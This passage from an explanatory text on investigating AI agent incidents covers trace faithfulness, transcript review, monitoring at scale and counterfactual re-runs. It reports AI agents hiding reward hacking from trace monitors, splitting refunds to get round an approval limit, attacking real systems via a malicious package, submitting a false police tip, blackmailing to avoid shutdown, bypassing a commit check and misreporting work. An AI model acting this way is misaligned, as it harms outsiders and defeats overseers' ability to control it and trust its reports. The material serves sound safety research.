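A language-model agent seems to leave a better record of its reasons than Uber's car did, because it works by producing text. The transcript contains the agent's instructions, its tool calls and their results, and its messages to the user. Most current models also write a reasoning trace, the text in which they work out what to do next, so a reviewer can often find a stated reason just before an action.

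Reviewers can check much of a transcript against other records. The stated reasons are harder to check, because a model can write a plausible reason that had no effect on what it did.

### An invented refund, line by line

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle complaints, and a customer reports that a lamp arrived broken. The transcript has six entries.

| Entry | Content | What it proves | What it leaves open |
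|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Instructions | Refund damaged goods, but get a manager's approval for anything above $50 | The model received the limit | Whether the limit affected its actions |
| 2. Result from the order database | One lamp, $80 | The model received the correct order | Whether it interpreted the order correctly |
| 3. Reasoning trace | The lamp and its shade are separate items, so two refunds of $40 are in order | The model wrote this reason before paying | Whether this reason led to the two payments |
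| 4. Tool calls | Refund $40, then refund $40 again | The agent requested both payments | Whether it would have split a smaller refund |
| 5. Result from the payment system | Both payments accepted | The system reported success | Whether the money reached the customer |
| 6. Final message | The customer has a full refund, in line with the policy | The agent gave the shop this account | Whether the account is true |

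If the log is complete and authentic, the shop doesn't need the reasoning trace to conclude that the agent paid $80 for one lamp without approval.

A shop that wants to know why an agent split the payment for a lamp can check the agent's trace, which treats the shade as a separate item. The order lists only one item, so the agent may have misread it. Or the $50 payment limit may have led the agent to split the payment, and the remark about the shade only made the split look proper. Clearer order data would help only in the first case. The transcript fits both explanations, so to choose between them the shop would have to run the agent again with a cheaper lamp or a higher limit.

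### How often reasoning traces leave out the cause

Researchers can measure how often a model's reasoning trace omits a cause of its answer by planting the cause themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was probably the cause, and a complete trace would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

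The same researchers also trained models on tasks with a scoring flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six tasks, fewer than 2% of their traces mentioned it.

These results come from models of early 2025 and from short questions, where a model can follow a hint without writing anything about it. In longer tasks, the model has to write down more of its intermediate steps, so the trace may reveal more. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), when they used one language model to look for cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitoring model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning trace, but only 60% when it saw the actions alone.

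They then tried to train the model not to cheat by lowering its reward whenever the monitor found a plan to cheat in the trace. The model could avoid this penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing down the plan. With enough training, it still cheated at a high rate, but its trace no longer revealed the intention. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the developer ever rewarded or penalised the content of traces, because that would make a clean trace weaker evidence.

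Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides evidence from real incidents. In the most serious one, Anthropic had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise against a fictional firm. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

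Throughout the run, the model mostly described the internet as a simulation in its trace. On that basis, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's statements.

To test the trace, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, without its context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies classified 79% of the results as evidence of a real system. In the original run, the trace clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only 1% of actions and described it as part of the simulation in 72%. In the other 27%, the trace did not address whether the evidence was real.

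Despite this gap, the trace could be an accurate record of a wrong conclusion. The long exercise began in a network that really was simulated, and this might have biased the model's interpretation of each new result. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Either way, the original explanation was inadequate because it identified the misconfiguration as the thing to fix and left out the model's poor ability to recognise a real target.

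The trace was still useful because it showed that the model had considered whether it was on the real internet, which a reviewer could not have learned from the list of commands alone. At one point the model wrote that the site's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it wrote that an upload to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation.

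### Asking the agent afterwards

An investigator can also ask an agent why it acted, but the model generates its answer after the event. A copy of the model that receives the transcript can infer a likely reason from it, much as an outside reader would. Because the copy has the same weights, it also repeats much of the original internal computation when it processes the transcript. Its answer could in principle draw on that computation as well as the words, but nothing ensures that it does. Unlike this later answer, the reasoning trace came before the action and could have influenced it.

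Anthropic cut the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and inserted a question about whether the model's actions might affect real systems.

| Point in the run | Share of answers that acknowledged possible real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Just after the model committed to uploading the package, near action 70 | About 88% |
| Action 250 | About 15% |
| Publication of the package, near action 1,400 | Close to zero |
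| Just after action 1,690 | About 40% |

The model had seen more evidence of a real internet by action 1,400 than by action 70, yet its answers had moved away from what that evidence supported. The late jump followed a compaction, in which software replaces the earlier part of a long run with a summary so that the model can continue. An earlier compaction, near action 870, had preceded the fall to almost zero. To explain an answer or any other action, investigators therefore need to know what text was still available to the model at the time.

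When the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. In other tests, after the model conceded some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the concession in 56% of these cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

Anthropic nevertheless trusts reasoning traces and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That makes them a reasonable place to start, but it doesn't make any one answer reliable. An investigator who asks a single question at the end of a run may learn mainly how the model responds to that wording at that moment. Asking at several points and in several ways would at least show whether the answer is stable.

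### Turning a transcript into a report

A more ordinary problem is that few people will read a long transcript. The Mythos 5 run had 1,881 actions. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that turns a transcript, or execution trace, into a structured report and a short narrative for people without technical training.

A language model first divides the user's goal into requirements that someone could check separately. In the refund case, one requirement might be that each payment is within the limit or has a manager's approval. The language model then goes through the transcript and, at each step, uses the agent's next action to propose which requirements the agent treated as settled and what evidence supported them. Every proposal must cite particular entries in the transcript, and ordinary code discards proposals with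 unsuitable citations. The code then gives each requirement one of eight labels.

| Agent acts as if the requirement is settled | Agent's own text supports this | Tool results support this | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
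| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

The framework counts the first four labels as consistent behaviour and the last four as mismatches. The shop's agent would probably get "self grounded" for the approval requirement, because its reasoning trace described two separate items, each below the limit, and no tool result supported this description. The report would then list the most suspicious step in the run as consistent, so a reviewer should read the "self grounded" steps as carefully as the mismatches.

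Vineis and colleagues tested the framework on 548 transcripts. Three agents had each answered 116 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools, and two of them had also answered 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. For 32 of the transcripts, a person wrote the structured report by hand. The framework's reports scored an average of 0.816 out of 1 for how well they matched these references. When the researchers asked the same language model to fill in the whole report at once, its reports scored 0.061.

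Much of that gap is due to the scoring. A single mistake about a requirement, such as citing the wrong evidence, meant no credit for that requirement at that step. The language model was also a lightweight one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The narratives are easier to compare. People gave a positive overall rating to 97% of the framework's narratives, but to only 31% of those the model wrote directly from the transcript. They rated 73% of the direct narratives positively for completeness, but judged 46% plainly unfaithful to the transcript.

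Here "faithful" means faithful to the transcript, a weaker standard than naming the factors that produced the decision. A narrative in which the agent made two refunds because it counted the lamp and shade separately would match the transcript, but it would be wrong if the agent had split the payment because of the limit. Vineis and colleagues accept that their framework can explain only what the log contains, and they tested it only on question answering, where agents have few opportunities to do harm.

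### Logs that changed a headline result

Some of the best evidence that reading transcripts is useful comes from tests of agents. A benchmark usually reports only how many tasks an agent passed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which the logs showed that such a score was misleading.

| Benchmark | What the logs revealed | Effect on the score |
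|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench Airline (customer service) | Half the tasks had errors or ambiguities | Average rose from 20.8% to 40.0% without them |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Agents found published solutions online | Too high |
| SWE-Bench (repairing software) | Agents looked up later versions of the code | Too high |
| HCAST (software tasks) | A scoring bug | 16% too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
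| CORE-Bench (reproducing research) | Graders accepted too narrow a range of numbers | 17% too low for Claude Opus 4.5 |

Kirgis and colleagues did their own analysis of τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark of 50 tasks in which an agent must help a simulated customer while following an airline's policy. The score measures how reliably an agent passes the same task five times in a row. After reading the logs, the researchers found fault with 25 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the policy. Another eight had unclear instructions, and the other eight had database or grading errors. Thirteen models averaged 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% on the sound half, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the faulty half. The original score therefore reflected the benchmark's mistakes almost as much as the agents' ability.

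Agents with similar scores can also behave very differently. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well on the sound tasks. But in the 13 tasks where the customer pressed for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

The paper recommends four principles that apply to post-operation reviews as well as benchmarks. Reviewers should first decide what they want to establish, because that determines which errors matter. If the shop only wants to find improper refunds, it should tolerate false alarms, since staff can check each one. If it wants to know how common improper refunds are, it needs to estimate both false alarms and misses.

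Reviewers should then check that the log contains everything they need to answer their question. The agent's instructions may be spread across the task, the surrounding software and the model provider, and reviewers can't identify a broken rule without them.

The third principle is to write a rubric, a step-by-step procedure for labelling transcripts, and compare its labels with human judgments on transcripts that weren't used to write it. Finally, reviewers should compare how often the label appears across different outcomes, and avoid claims about causes unless they have done an experiment. If the shop's agent splits refunds on $30 orders as often as on $80 ones, the approval limit is a poor explanation. If it splits only the larger refunds, the limit is a more likely explanation, but expensive orders may also contain more items, which could explain the splitting instead.

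### Searching millions of transcripts

A developer may have far more transcripts than people can read. Reviewers can read a random sample to estimate how often something common happens, but they are very unlikely to find rare events that way. The four incidents in Anthropic's September report involved seven runs, and the company eventually searched about 481 million transcripts. If each run had left one transcript in that collection, a random sample of 10,000 would have had about a 1 in 7,000 chance of including any of them. If reviewers found nothing bad in a sample of that size, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 transcripts were bad, which could still mean more than 140,000 in the whole collection.

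Developers use software to choose which transcripts people read. A simple filter can look for particular signs, such as a public web address. A language model can summarise each transcript, which makes reading faster but may leave out the important detail. For example, "completed a contact form" could accurately describe sending either a harmless message or a dangerous one. A language model can also assess the whole transcript against a rubric.

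Kirgis and colleagues compared their own list of 25 faulty airline tasks with the results from two AI readers and an earlier manual check by a team at Amazon.

| Reader | Faulty tasks found, out of 25 | Sound tasks wrongly flagged, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 20 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 9 |

The AI readers missed very little, but this may overstate how much they catch, because the researchers had used AI readers to produce the first list of suspect tasks before checking every task by hand. The number of false alarms was manageable with 50 tasks, but at Sonnet 4.5's rate, a search of 9 million harmless transcripts would produce more than 3 million false alarms.

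AI readers can also give ratings that are too high. In a comparison by Vineis and colleagues, an AI judge gave a positive overall rating to 83% of the narratives that a model had written directly from transcripts, while people did so for 22%. Across all the narratives, the judge caught only 11 of the 33 that people had rated poorly. It did much better on the narrower task of comparing narratives with the framework's structured reports, which were a better reference, and identified 14 of the 16 that people had found unfaithful.

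The agent's own reasoning can also mislead an AI reader. Anthropic tested newer monitors, which look for sabotage and extreme recklessness in reasoning traces, on the old incidents. They caught the others but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the trace led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated and the harm as unreal. AI readers likewise excused some of the agents they reviewed after the July 2026 OpenAI incident. A sensible precaution is to give one reader the full transcript and another only the actions and tool results. The copies of Mythos 5 that saw only the tool results were much better at recognising a real system.

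Even a good reader will miss an incident if its transcript is left out of the review. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which the model might have reached the internet. The AI agent that helped assemble them missed some that qualified. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

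Anthropic then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging but only modest evidence that there was nothing else to find, because a search can be good at finding the kind of incident its designers already know about and still miss other kinds.

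### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described four kinds of less serious incidents. Claude models had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, and it notified each agency.

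In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, which had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, then submitted the form.

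The page contained no description of the killer, so a reviewer could prove from the transcript alone that this part of the tip was false. The reason for the false tip is less clear. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviours in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. That does not obviously fit the tip, since the instructions left the model free to submit the form. The model may have treated writing a plausible message as part of filling in the page.

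Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October. The police, who had not known about the tip, then found it in the website's records, labelled "spam", and confirmed that it had never reached them. Anthropic had taken 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to notify the police, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

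The company had searched its transcripts during that time, but for other things. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes monitors that checked for models escaping their test environments and for faults in those environments. The September search was for incidents as serious as the break-ins. Neither search was likely to find the tip, because the model sent it through an ordinary form on a website that the test had directed it to. An investigator looking for such cases would have had to ask a different question, such as whether the agent had sent an outsider a false statement.

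Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It could still investigate the tip because it had kept the transcript well beyond 30 days, its default retention period for customer data in 2025.

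## Testing an explanation by re-running the system

The shop could not tell from the transcript whether its agent had split the refund because it misread the order or because of the $50 limit. To find out, the shop can re-run the agent from just before the payment, with one detail changed, and see what it does. This would be impossible with a human employee.

### The but-for test

Courts often ask whether harm would have happened "but for" a particular act. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, an English case from the 1960s, a hospital doctor sent a sick man home without examining him, and the man died of arsenic poisoning. The doctor had been negligent, but the widow lost her claim because the arsenic would have killed her husband even with proper care. The court had to rely on medical opinion to decide this because nobody could repeat the events to see what would have happened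 if the man had been treated properly.

An investigator with a saved copy of a neural network can repeat the night. If the network always gives the same output for the same input, one re-run without the suspected factor is enough. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the investigator has to re-run it many times and compare rates. If p₁ is the share of runs that end in the action when the factor is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent, then

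effect of the factor = p₁ − p₀.

Here are some invented results for the shop.

| Version of the task | Runs | Runs with a split refund |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 | 30 |
| Approval limit raised from $50 to $100 | 100 | 3 |
| Order states that the lamp and shade are one item | 100 | 28 |

These results suggest that the limit caused the splits. If the agent had been misreading the order, a clearer order would have prevented most of the splits, and a higher limit would have made little difference. The shop should therefore have its payment system add up all refunds on the same order.

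The comparison depends on the unchanged runs, which are easy to forget. People investigate a run because it went wrong, so it may have been unusual. This agent splits the refund only 30% of the time, so a single re-run with an irrelevant change, such as a different customer name, would have a 70% chance of appearing to fix the problem.

The but-for test fails when two causes are each sufficient to produce the outcome. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, removing only one fire would not have saved the house. An investigator who removes one suspected factor at a time may therefore wrongly conclude that none of them was a cause.

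### One instruction in a blackmail test

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models in simulated workplaces where a harmful act would help the model keep its position or goal. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone to prevent its shutdown in 96% of runs, which looked like evidence of a drive for self-preservation.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating misaligned behaviour, describes a later study by Hopman and colleagues. The prompt in their blackmail test told the model to analyse its situation and what that implied for "your ability to continue pursuing your goals". When they removed this instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%.

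The difference is 68 percentage points. Its precision depends on the number of runs. Assuming 100 runs of each version, the standard error is

√(0.86 × 0.14 / 100 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 100) ≈ 0.052,

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times that far each way, or about 10 points. The true effect would then probably lie between 58 and 78 points. With only 10 runs of each version, the margin would be 32 points, still enough to show that the instruction mattered but not by how much.

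The rates also set a minimum for the chance that the instruction made the difference in an individual run. Out of 100 runs with the instruction, 86 end in blackmail. Without it, only 18 would, so at least 68 of the 86 depended on the instruction. The chance that the instruction was a but-for cause in any one of these 86 runs is therefore at least 68/86, or 79%. That would meet the usual civil standard of proof, but probably not the criminal one.

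A large effect from the instruction does not rule out self-preservation as a cause. The instruction drew attention to the model's own future, so it might have brought out an existing tendency instead of creating one. To test this, researchers would have to keep the instruction and remove the threat of shutdown. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the reasoning trace had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate. This counts against self-preservation as the main cause but leaves the remaining 18% unexplained.

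In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran new simulations on models from six developers. It separated cases where a model carries out a user's harmful request from cases where the model acts on its own motives. A reviewer needs the same distinction, because much of the responsibility may lie with the user when the model was carrying out their request.

### Several causes at once

Most actions have more than one cause. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to improve an email asking investors to fund a company. The files included a legal review, which revealed that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs.

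When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, the rate fell to zero, so the behavior would not have occurred without it. The model's reasoning traces mentioned ethics, the law, and harm to investors, so to find out why the material mattered, the researchers removed each of these concerns from the documents in turn. Removing the ethical content cut the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several concerns together.

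Moving the company's client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but lowered the rate once the researchers had removed several of the other reasons. An investigator who tested each factor separately would have concluded that the country was irrelevant.

They also kept the content the same and changed the recipient. The model warned the company's board in 88% of runs, a reporter in 29%, a regulator in 23% and landlords in 11%. If ethics had been its only reason, it should have warned regulators and reporters at least as often as the board. The pattern fits much better with a concern for people with money at stake. The model's explanations had given little sign of this. In them, it endorsed many reasons at once. The ethical reason had the largest effect but was not the one it endorsed most often.

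### Mistakes and misalignment

Model forensics applies these methods to AI agents that have done something alarming. Suppose a company's coding agent deletes the program that monitors it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this a mistake if the agent caused the harm without realising it, for example while trying to make the system faster. The paper calls it misalignment if the agent knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead anyway.

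The company's response depends on whether the agent made a mistake or was misaligned. If it made a mistake, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. A misaligned agent could look for a way around the filter, so the company would need stronger and more expensive controls.

It is hard to say what a network "knew", because one part of its computation might represent an action as forbidden while another part produces it. The post therefore treats a motive as a simple factor that helps to explain a model's behaviour in many situations. A claim about a motive predicts what the model will do in situations nobody has tried, so trying them could show the claim to be wrong.

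Alarming behaviour has often turned out to have a less alarming explanation. The post lists ten cases, including the five below. The first comes from a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks.

| What the model did | What it looked like | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results after receiving fake defamatory articles about Anthropic | Deception | The model treated the articles as an attack hidden in its input, which training had taught it to ignore |
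| Models solving maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism | Self-preservation | The instructions conflicted, and the behaviour stopped when researchers gave the shutdown instruction priority |
| Gemini 3 Pro broke a rule to use only one tool | Deception | The tool was faulty, and the behaviour stopped when the instructions covered that situation |
| Kimi K2 Thinking copied known answers into a prompt it was supposed to improve | Cheating | The model stopped when it had to write after every turn whether it might be doing this |
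| DeepSeek R1 underperformed on a maths test | Hiding its ability | The model often read a document about the consequences of a high score as an instruction to do badly |

Some of these findings are stronger than others. The researchers concluded that Kimi K2 Thinking stopped copying answers because the question corrected its judgment, but a model that had cheated knowingly might also stop once it had to report on itself every turn. Researchers discussed a similar ambiguity in the comments on *Why did my model do that?*. A model may deliberately underperform to avoid the consequences of deployment, or because it thinks the user would want that. One of the post's authors replied that they regretted wording a conclusion so strongly.

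*Model Incrimination* sets out a two-step procedure. Investigators first read the reasoning trace to collect possible explanations. The trace may be unfaithful, but at this stage it only has to suggest ideas. Investigators then work out what each explanation predicts and change the task to test that prediction. Because nobody knows the true cause, the paper's standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments.

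The paper tests this on six simulated agent tasks, including a blocked software commit and a version of the maths test in the table. It finds that cheating for a higher score is strategic in the most advanced models but not in weaker ones.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and the type errors

In the commit task, the model had to add a marker file to a software library, write a script that ran a type checker before every commit, and then commit the file. A type checker looks for places where code receives the wrong kind of data, such as text instead of a number. The library already contained many such errors, so the new script blocked the model's own commit. The model could either fix all the errors or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

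The model's reasoning traces often contained remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work". In some traces, the model also argued that its approach was more proper than the user's. The remarks suggested laziness, a tendency to choose whatever takes less effort. But the model might have misunderstood the task and thought it was not supposed to fix the errors.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
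|---|---|---|
| The model avoids effort | With fewer errors to fix, it will take fewer workarounds | The rate fell smoothly as the number of errors fell |
| The model misunderstood the task | Asked about the situation in the third person, it will sometimes advise leaving the errors alone | It never did |
| The model knew the user would object | After a workaround, it will more often choose a narrow review that would miss the problem | It did not |

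The first two results support laziness as the explanation. The smooth decline is especially useful, because a misunderstanding about whether to fix errors would not obviously depend on how many errors there were.

In the third test, the researchers checked for misalignment by letting the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. If the model was hiding its workarounds, it should have chosen a narrow review more often in runs where it had used one than in runs where it had fixed everything. They saw no such difference and concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment.

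They put little weight on that missing evidence. The model might have noticed the test, misunderstood the choice of reviews, or knowingly taken a shortcut but been unwilling to hide it. The number of runs matters too. If 100 runs had produced 13 workarounds, and the model had chosen the broad review after every one, the true rate of narrow choices could still be as high as 21%, because at that rate the chance of 13 broad choices in a row is about 5% (0.79¹³).

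### A cheat that the trace described

A later study, *Why do models task game?*, describes a case where the trace looks much worse. The researchers asked DeepSeek v4 Pro to make a chart in a web dashboard load in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked. They told the model to mark its work as ready if it succeeded, and otherwise to undo its changes and leave the work as a draft. A local script measured speed and appearance, but the automatic checks that would normally enforce both were out of service.

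In one run, the model identified this gap early, wrote that the output should stay the same, and twice undid changes that altered the chart. After more than 100 steps, it settled on a version that took 143 milliseconds but matched only 7.7% of the original output. It reasoned that the instructions did not explicitly require a match, marked the work as ready, and wrote a commit message that did not mention the damage to the chart.

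By the post's definition, this is closer to misalignment than Kimi's shortcuts, because the model had repeatedly written down what the user wanted. The researchers also looked beyond the trace and found that DeepSeek's cheating depended causally on beliefs about oversight, on how capable the grader was, and on whether partial success earned points. A fixed habit of marking work as finished would not vary in this way. In other tasks, models misdescribed their work, but the trace showed no plan to do so. It often contained only a remark about summarising what they had done.

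The kind of cheating seen in the dashboard case appeared in only 2 of 77 runs. Rare behaviour takes many runs to investigate. If the true rate is 2.6% and a change to the task has no effect, there is still a 7% chance that 100 runs with the change will contain no cheating.

Investigators can save effort by restarting the agent partway through the original run, where the bad action may already be likely. They can also search for the turning point, where the bad action became likely. In the Mythos 5 run of 1,881 actions, they could restart many times from the middle. If the bad action was already likely there, they would next test the middle of the first half, and otherwise the middle of the second half. Eleven such steps would be enough to find a single turning point. But answers in that run swung back and forth, and a search by halves can miss one of several turning points.

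### Experiments that researchers have tuned

Researchers who want to study rare behaviour often adjust a test until the behaviour appears. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, warn that this can make an irrelevant factor look like a cause. Suppose a model sabotages 5% of runs whether or not anyone threatens to replace it. Researchers write 20 versions of a story containing a threat and run each 20 times. There is a 79% chance that at least one version will produce three or more cases of sabotage by luck, a rate of at least 15%. If they pick that version, remove the threat and run it again, the rate will probably fall back towards 5%, and they may wrongly conclude that the threat caused the sabotage.

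Running the chosen version again with the threat would correct for luck, but not fully for the tuning, because the researchers had fitted the story's other details to a version with a threat. Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute therefore tuned their tests on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models.

Their study collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings, such as one in which an assistant could hide a message recommending its own removal. They varied 12 factors independently. Six were strategic factors, such as a threat to the model or a conflict between its goal and people's wishes, which affected whether misbehaviour would serve some goal. The other six included instructions to act independently, irrelevant filler text and the date.

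The effect sizes here are odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds. The instruction in the blackmail test multiplied the odds by about 28, and the ethical content in the funding email multiplied the odds of a warning by about 3.4.

Strategic and non-strategic factors predicted misbehaviour about equally well. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflicts, but this varied a lot between models. This gives investigators a reason to test non-strategic explanations as seriously as strategic ones. If an agent hid a message about its own replacement, the wording of its instructions might have influenced it as much as the threat of replacement.

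A change in how often a behaviour occurs between conditions is more informative than a single rate. A model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown might have little tendency towards self-preservation, or it might leave alone any process that people have set up. Investigators can start to tell these apart by comparing cases where interference would work with cases where it would achieve nothing.

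### Simulating a crash

Vehicle engineers can apply the but-for test to a single event, because the motion of a car is much easier to calculate than a language model's next sentence. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software recognised the emergency when the SUV was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second). It then suppressed braking for one second. If it had instead braked immediately at 7 m/s², the limit Uber had set, and the brakes had responded without delay, the speed at impact would have been

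√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s,

or 18 mph instead of about 39. The suppression was therefore a but-for cause of such a violent impact. Whether it was a but-for cause of the collision itself is less certain. The slower car would have taken about 0.4 seconds longer to arrive, and the woman might have used that time to get clear.

Uber's test of newer software on the stored sensor data was simpler. Such a replay reliably shows when the software would first have reacted. But after the point where the car would have braked, the recorded images no longer match its position. To continue the test, engineers need a simulator that generates new sensor data and predicts how other people will move.

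Volvo used simulation to examine another possible cause. Uber kept the SUV's own emergency braking system off whenever the test software was driving. According to the NTSB's crash report, Volvo simulated the approach with that system on, in 20 versions that varied the pedestrian's movements. The SUV avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The variations matter because nobody can know exactly how she would have responded to a braking car.

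Simulation lets investigators test causes that would be too dangerous to repeat on a road, and calculate how severe the harm would have been. But it doesn't explain why a network misclassified someone. If the simulated images differ from real ones in some way that affects the network, the mistake may not recur in the simulation.

### Evidence from inside the network

When investigators change a prompt, they may change more than they intended. For example, removing a sentence about shutdown also makes the prompt shorter and perhaps less dramatic. Researchers with access to the weights can avoid this by leaving the prompt alone and changing the network's internal activity.

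OpenAI describes a method that starts with several responses to the same text, some with the behaviour in question and some without. The researchers calculate which internal features contributed more to the responses with the behaviour. They then strengthen or weaken those features while the model writes new responses, and grade the results. If the behaviour changes, the features have some causal influence on it.

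In one of their cases, a model they had trained to give inaccurate health information then misbehaved much more broadly. In related work on GPT-4o, OpenAI found a feature it called a "misaligned persona". A reasoning model with similar training sometimes described itself in its trace as having a "bad boy persona", so in that case the trace was consistent with the internal evidence. OpenAI notes that reasoning traces may become less useful in future, and that some models do not write them.

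Internal evidence can also help when a model might be behaving well only because it has noticed a test. For its 2025 system card on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and harmful behaviour became more common in some scenarios. Testers who could see only the model's behaviour would have had to rely on what it wrote about being tested.

These methods are harder to use on long agent runs. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) examines agents that try to click on web page elements that do not exist. A standard technique, activation patching, copies internal activity from one run into another to see whether the output changes, so the two runs must match closely. The researchers tried to create matching runs by removing the valid option that the agent had chosen. This led the agent to invent an option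 in only 38% of cases, and the runs diverged within one step. Sometimes the agent's choice did not change because the option still appeared in its history.

The same study points out that researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on ordinary text. The resulting features may miss things that matter only when a model acts, such as keeping to a plan over many steps.

It is also hard to know how well these methods would find a cause that nobody planted, because researchers often test them on models deliberately trained to misbehave. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that success depends strongly on how that training was done. Hidden behaviour is easy to find when it is added in a short round of extra training at the end, which is the usual method. A fault that arose during a commercial model's main training might be much harder to find.

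### What investigators can repeat

A re-run needs the original model and a close copy of the agent's surroundings. For a coding agent, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls for at least the full message history and snapshots of the file system. Outside services are harder to reproduce because nobody can return them to the state they were in when the agent sent an email, booked a flight or read a live web page. The post suggests that a language model could imitate their replies, but a wrong imitation might change what the agent does.

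*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) compares what different investigators could do after the same incident. In its example, a financial firm's assistant steers customers towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised payment. The cause might be corrupted training data, a false entry in the firm's document store, hidden instructions in a message, an update to the model, or weak controls on payments.

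| Investigator | What they can re-run | Causes they can test |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | The original weights, with altered inputs or internal activity | Corrupted training data and changes to the model |
| The financial firm | Its own documents, prompts and tools, with whatever model the developer now supplies | False documents, hidden instructions and weak payment controls |
| A regulator who sees only inputs and outputs | The public service, or a substitute model that imitates it | Few causes directly, and only with low confidence |

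No single investigator in the table can easily test all five causes, because the developer may lack the firm's documents and the firm lacks the model's weights. Silent updates make testing harder. If the developer has replaced the model since the incident, the firm may re-run the conversation, see nothing wrong, and attribute the incident to chance when in fact the update removed the fault. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe reliably proving which version was running as an unsolved problem.

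### Models that notice a test

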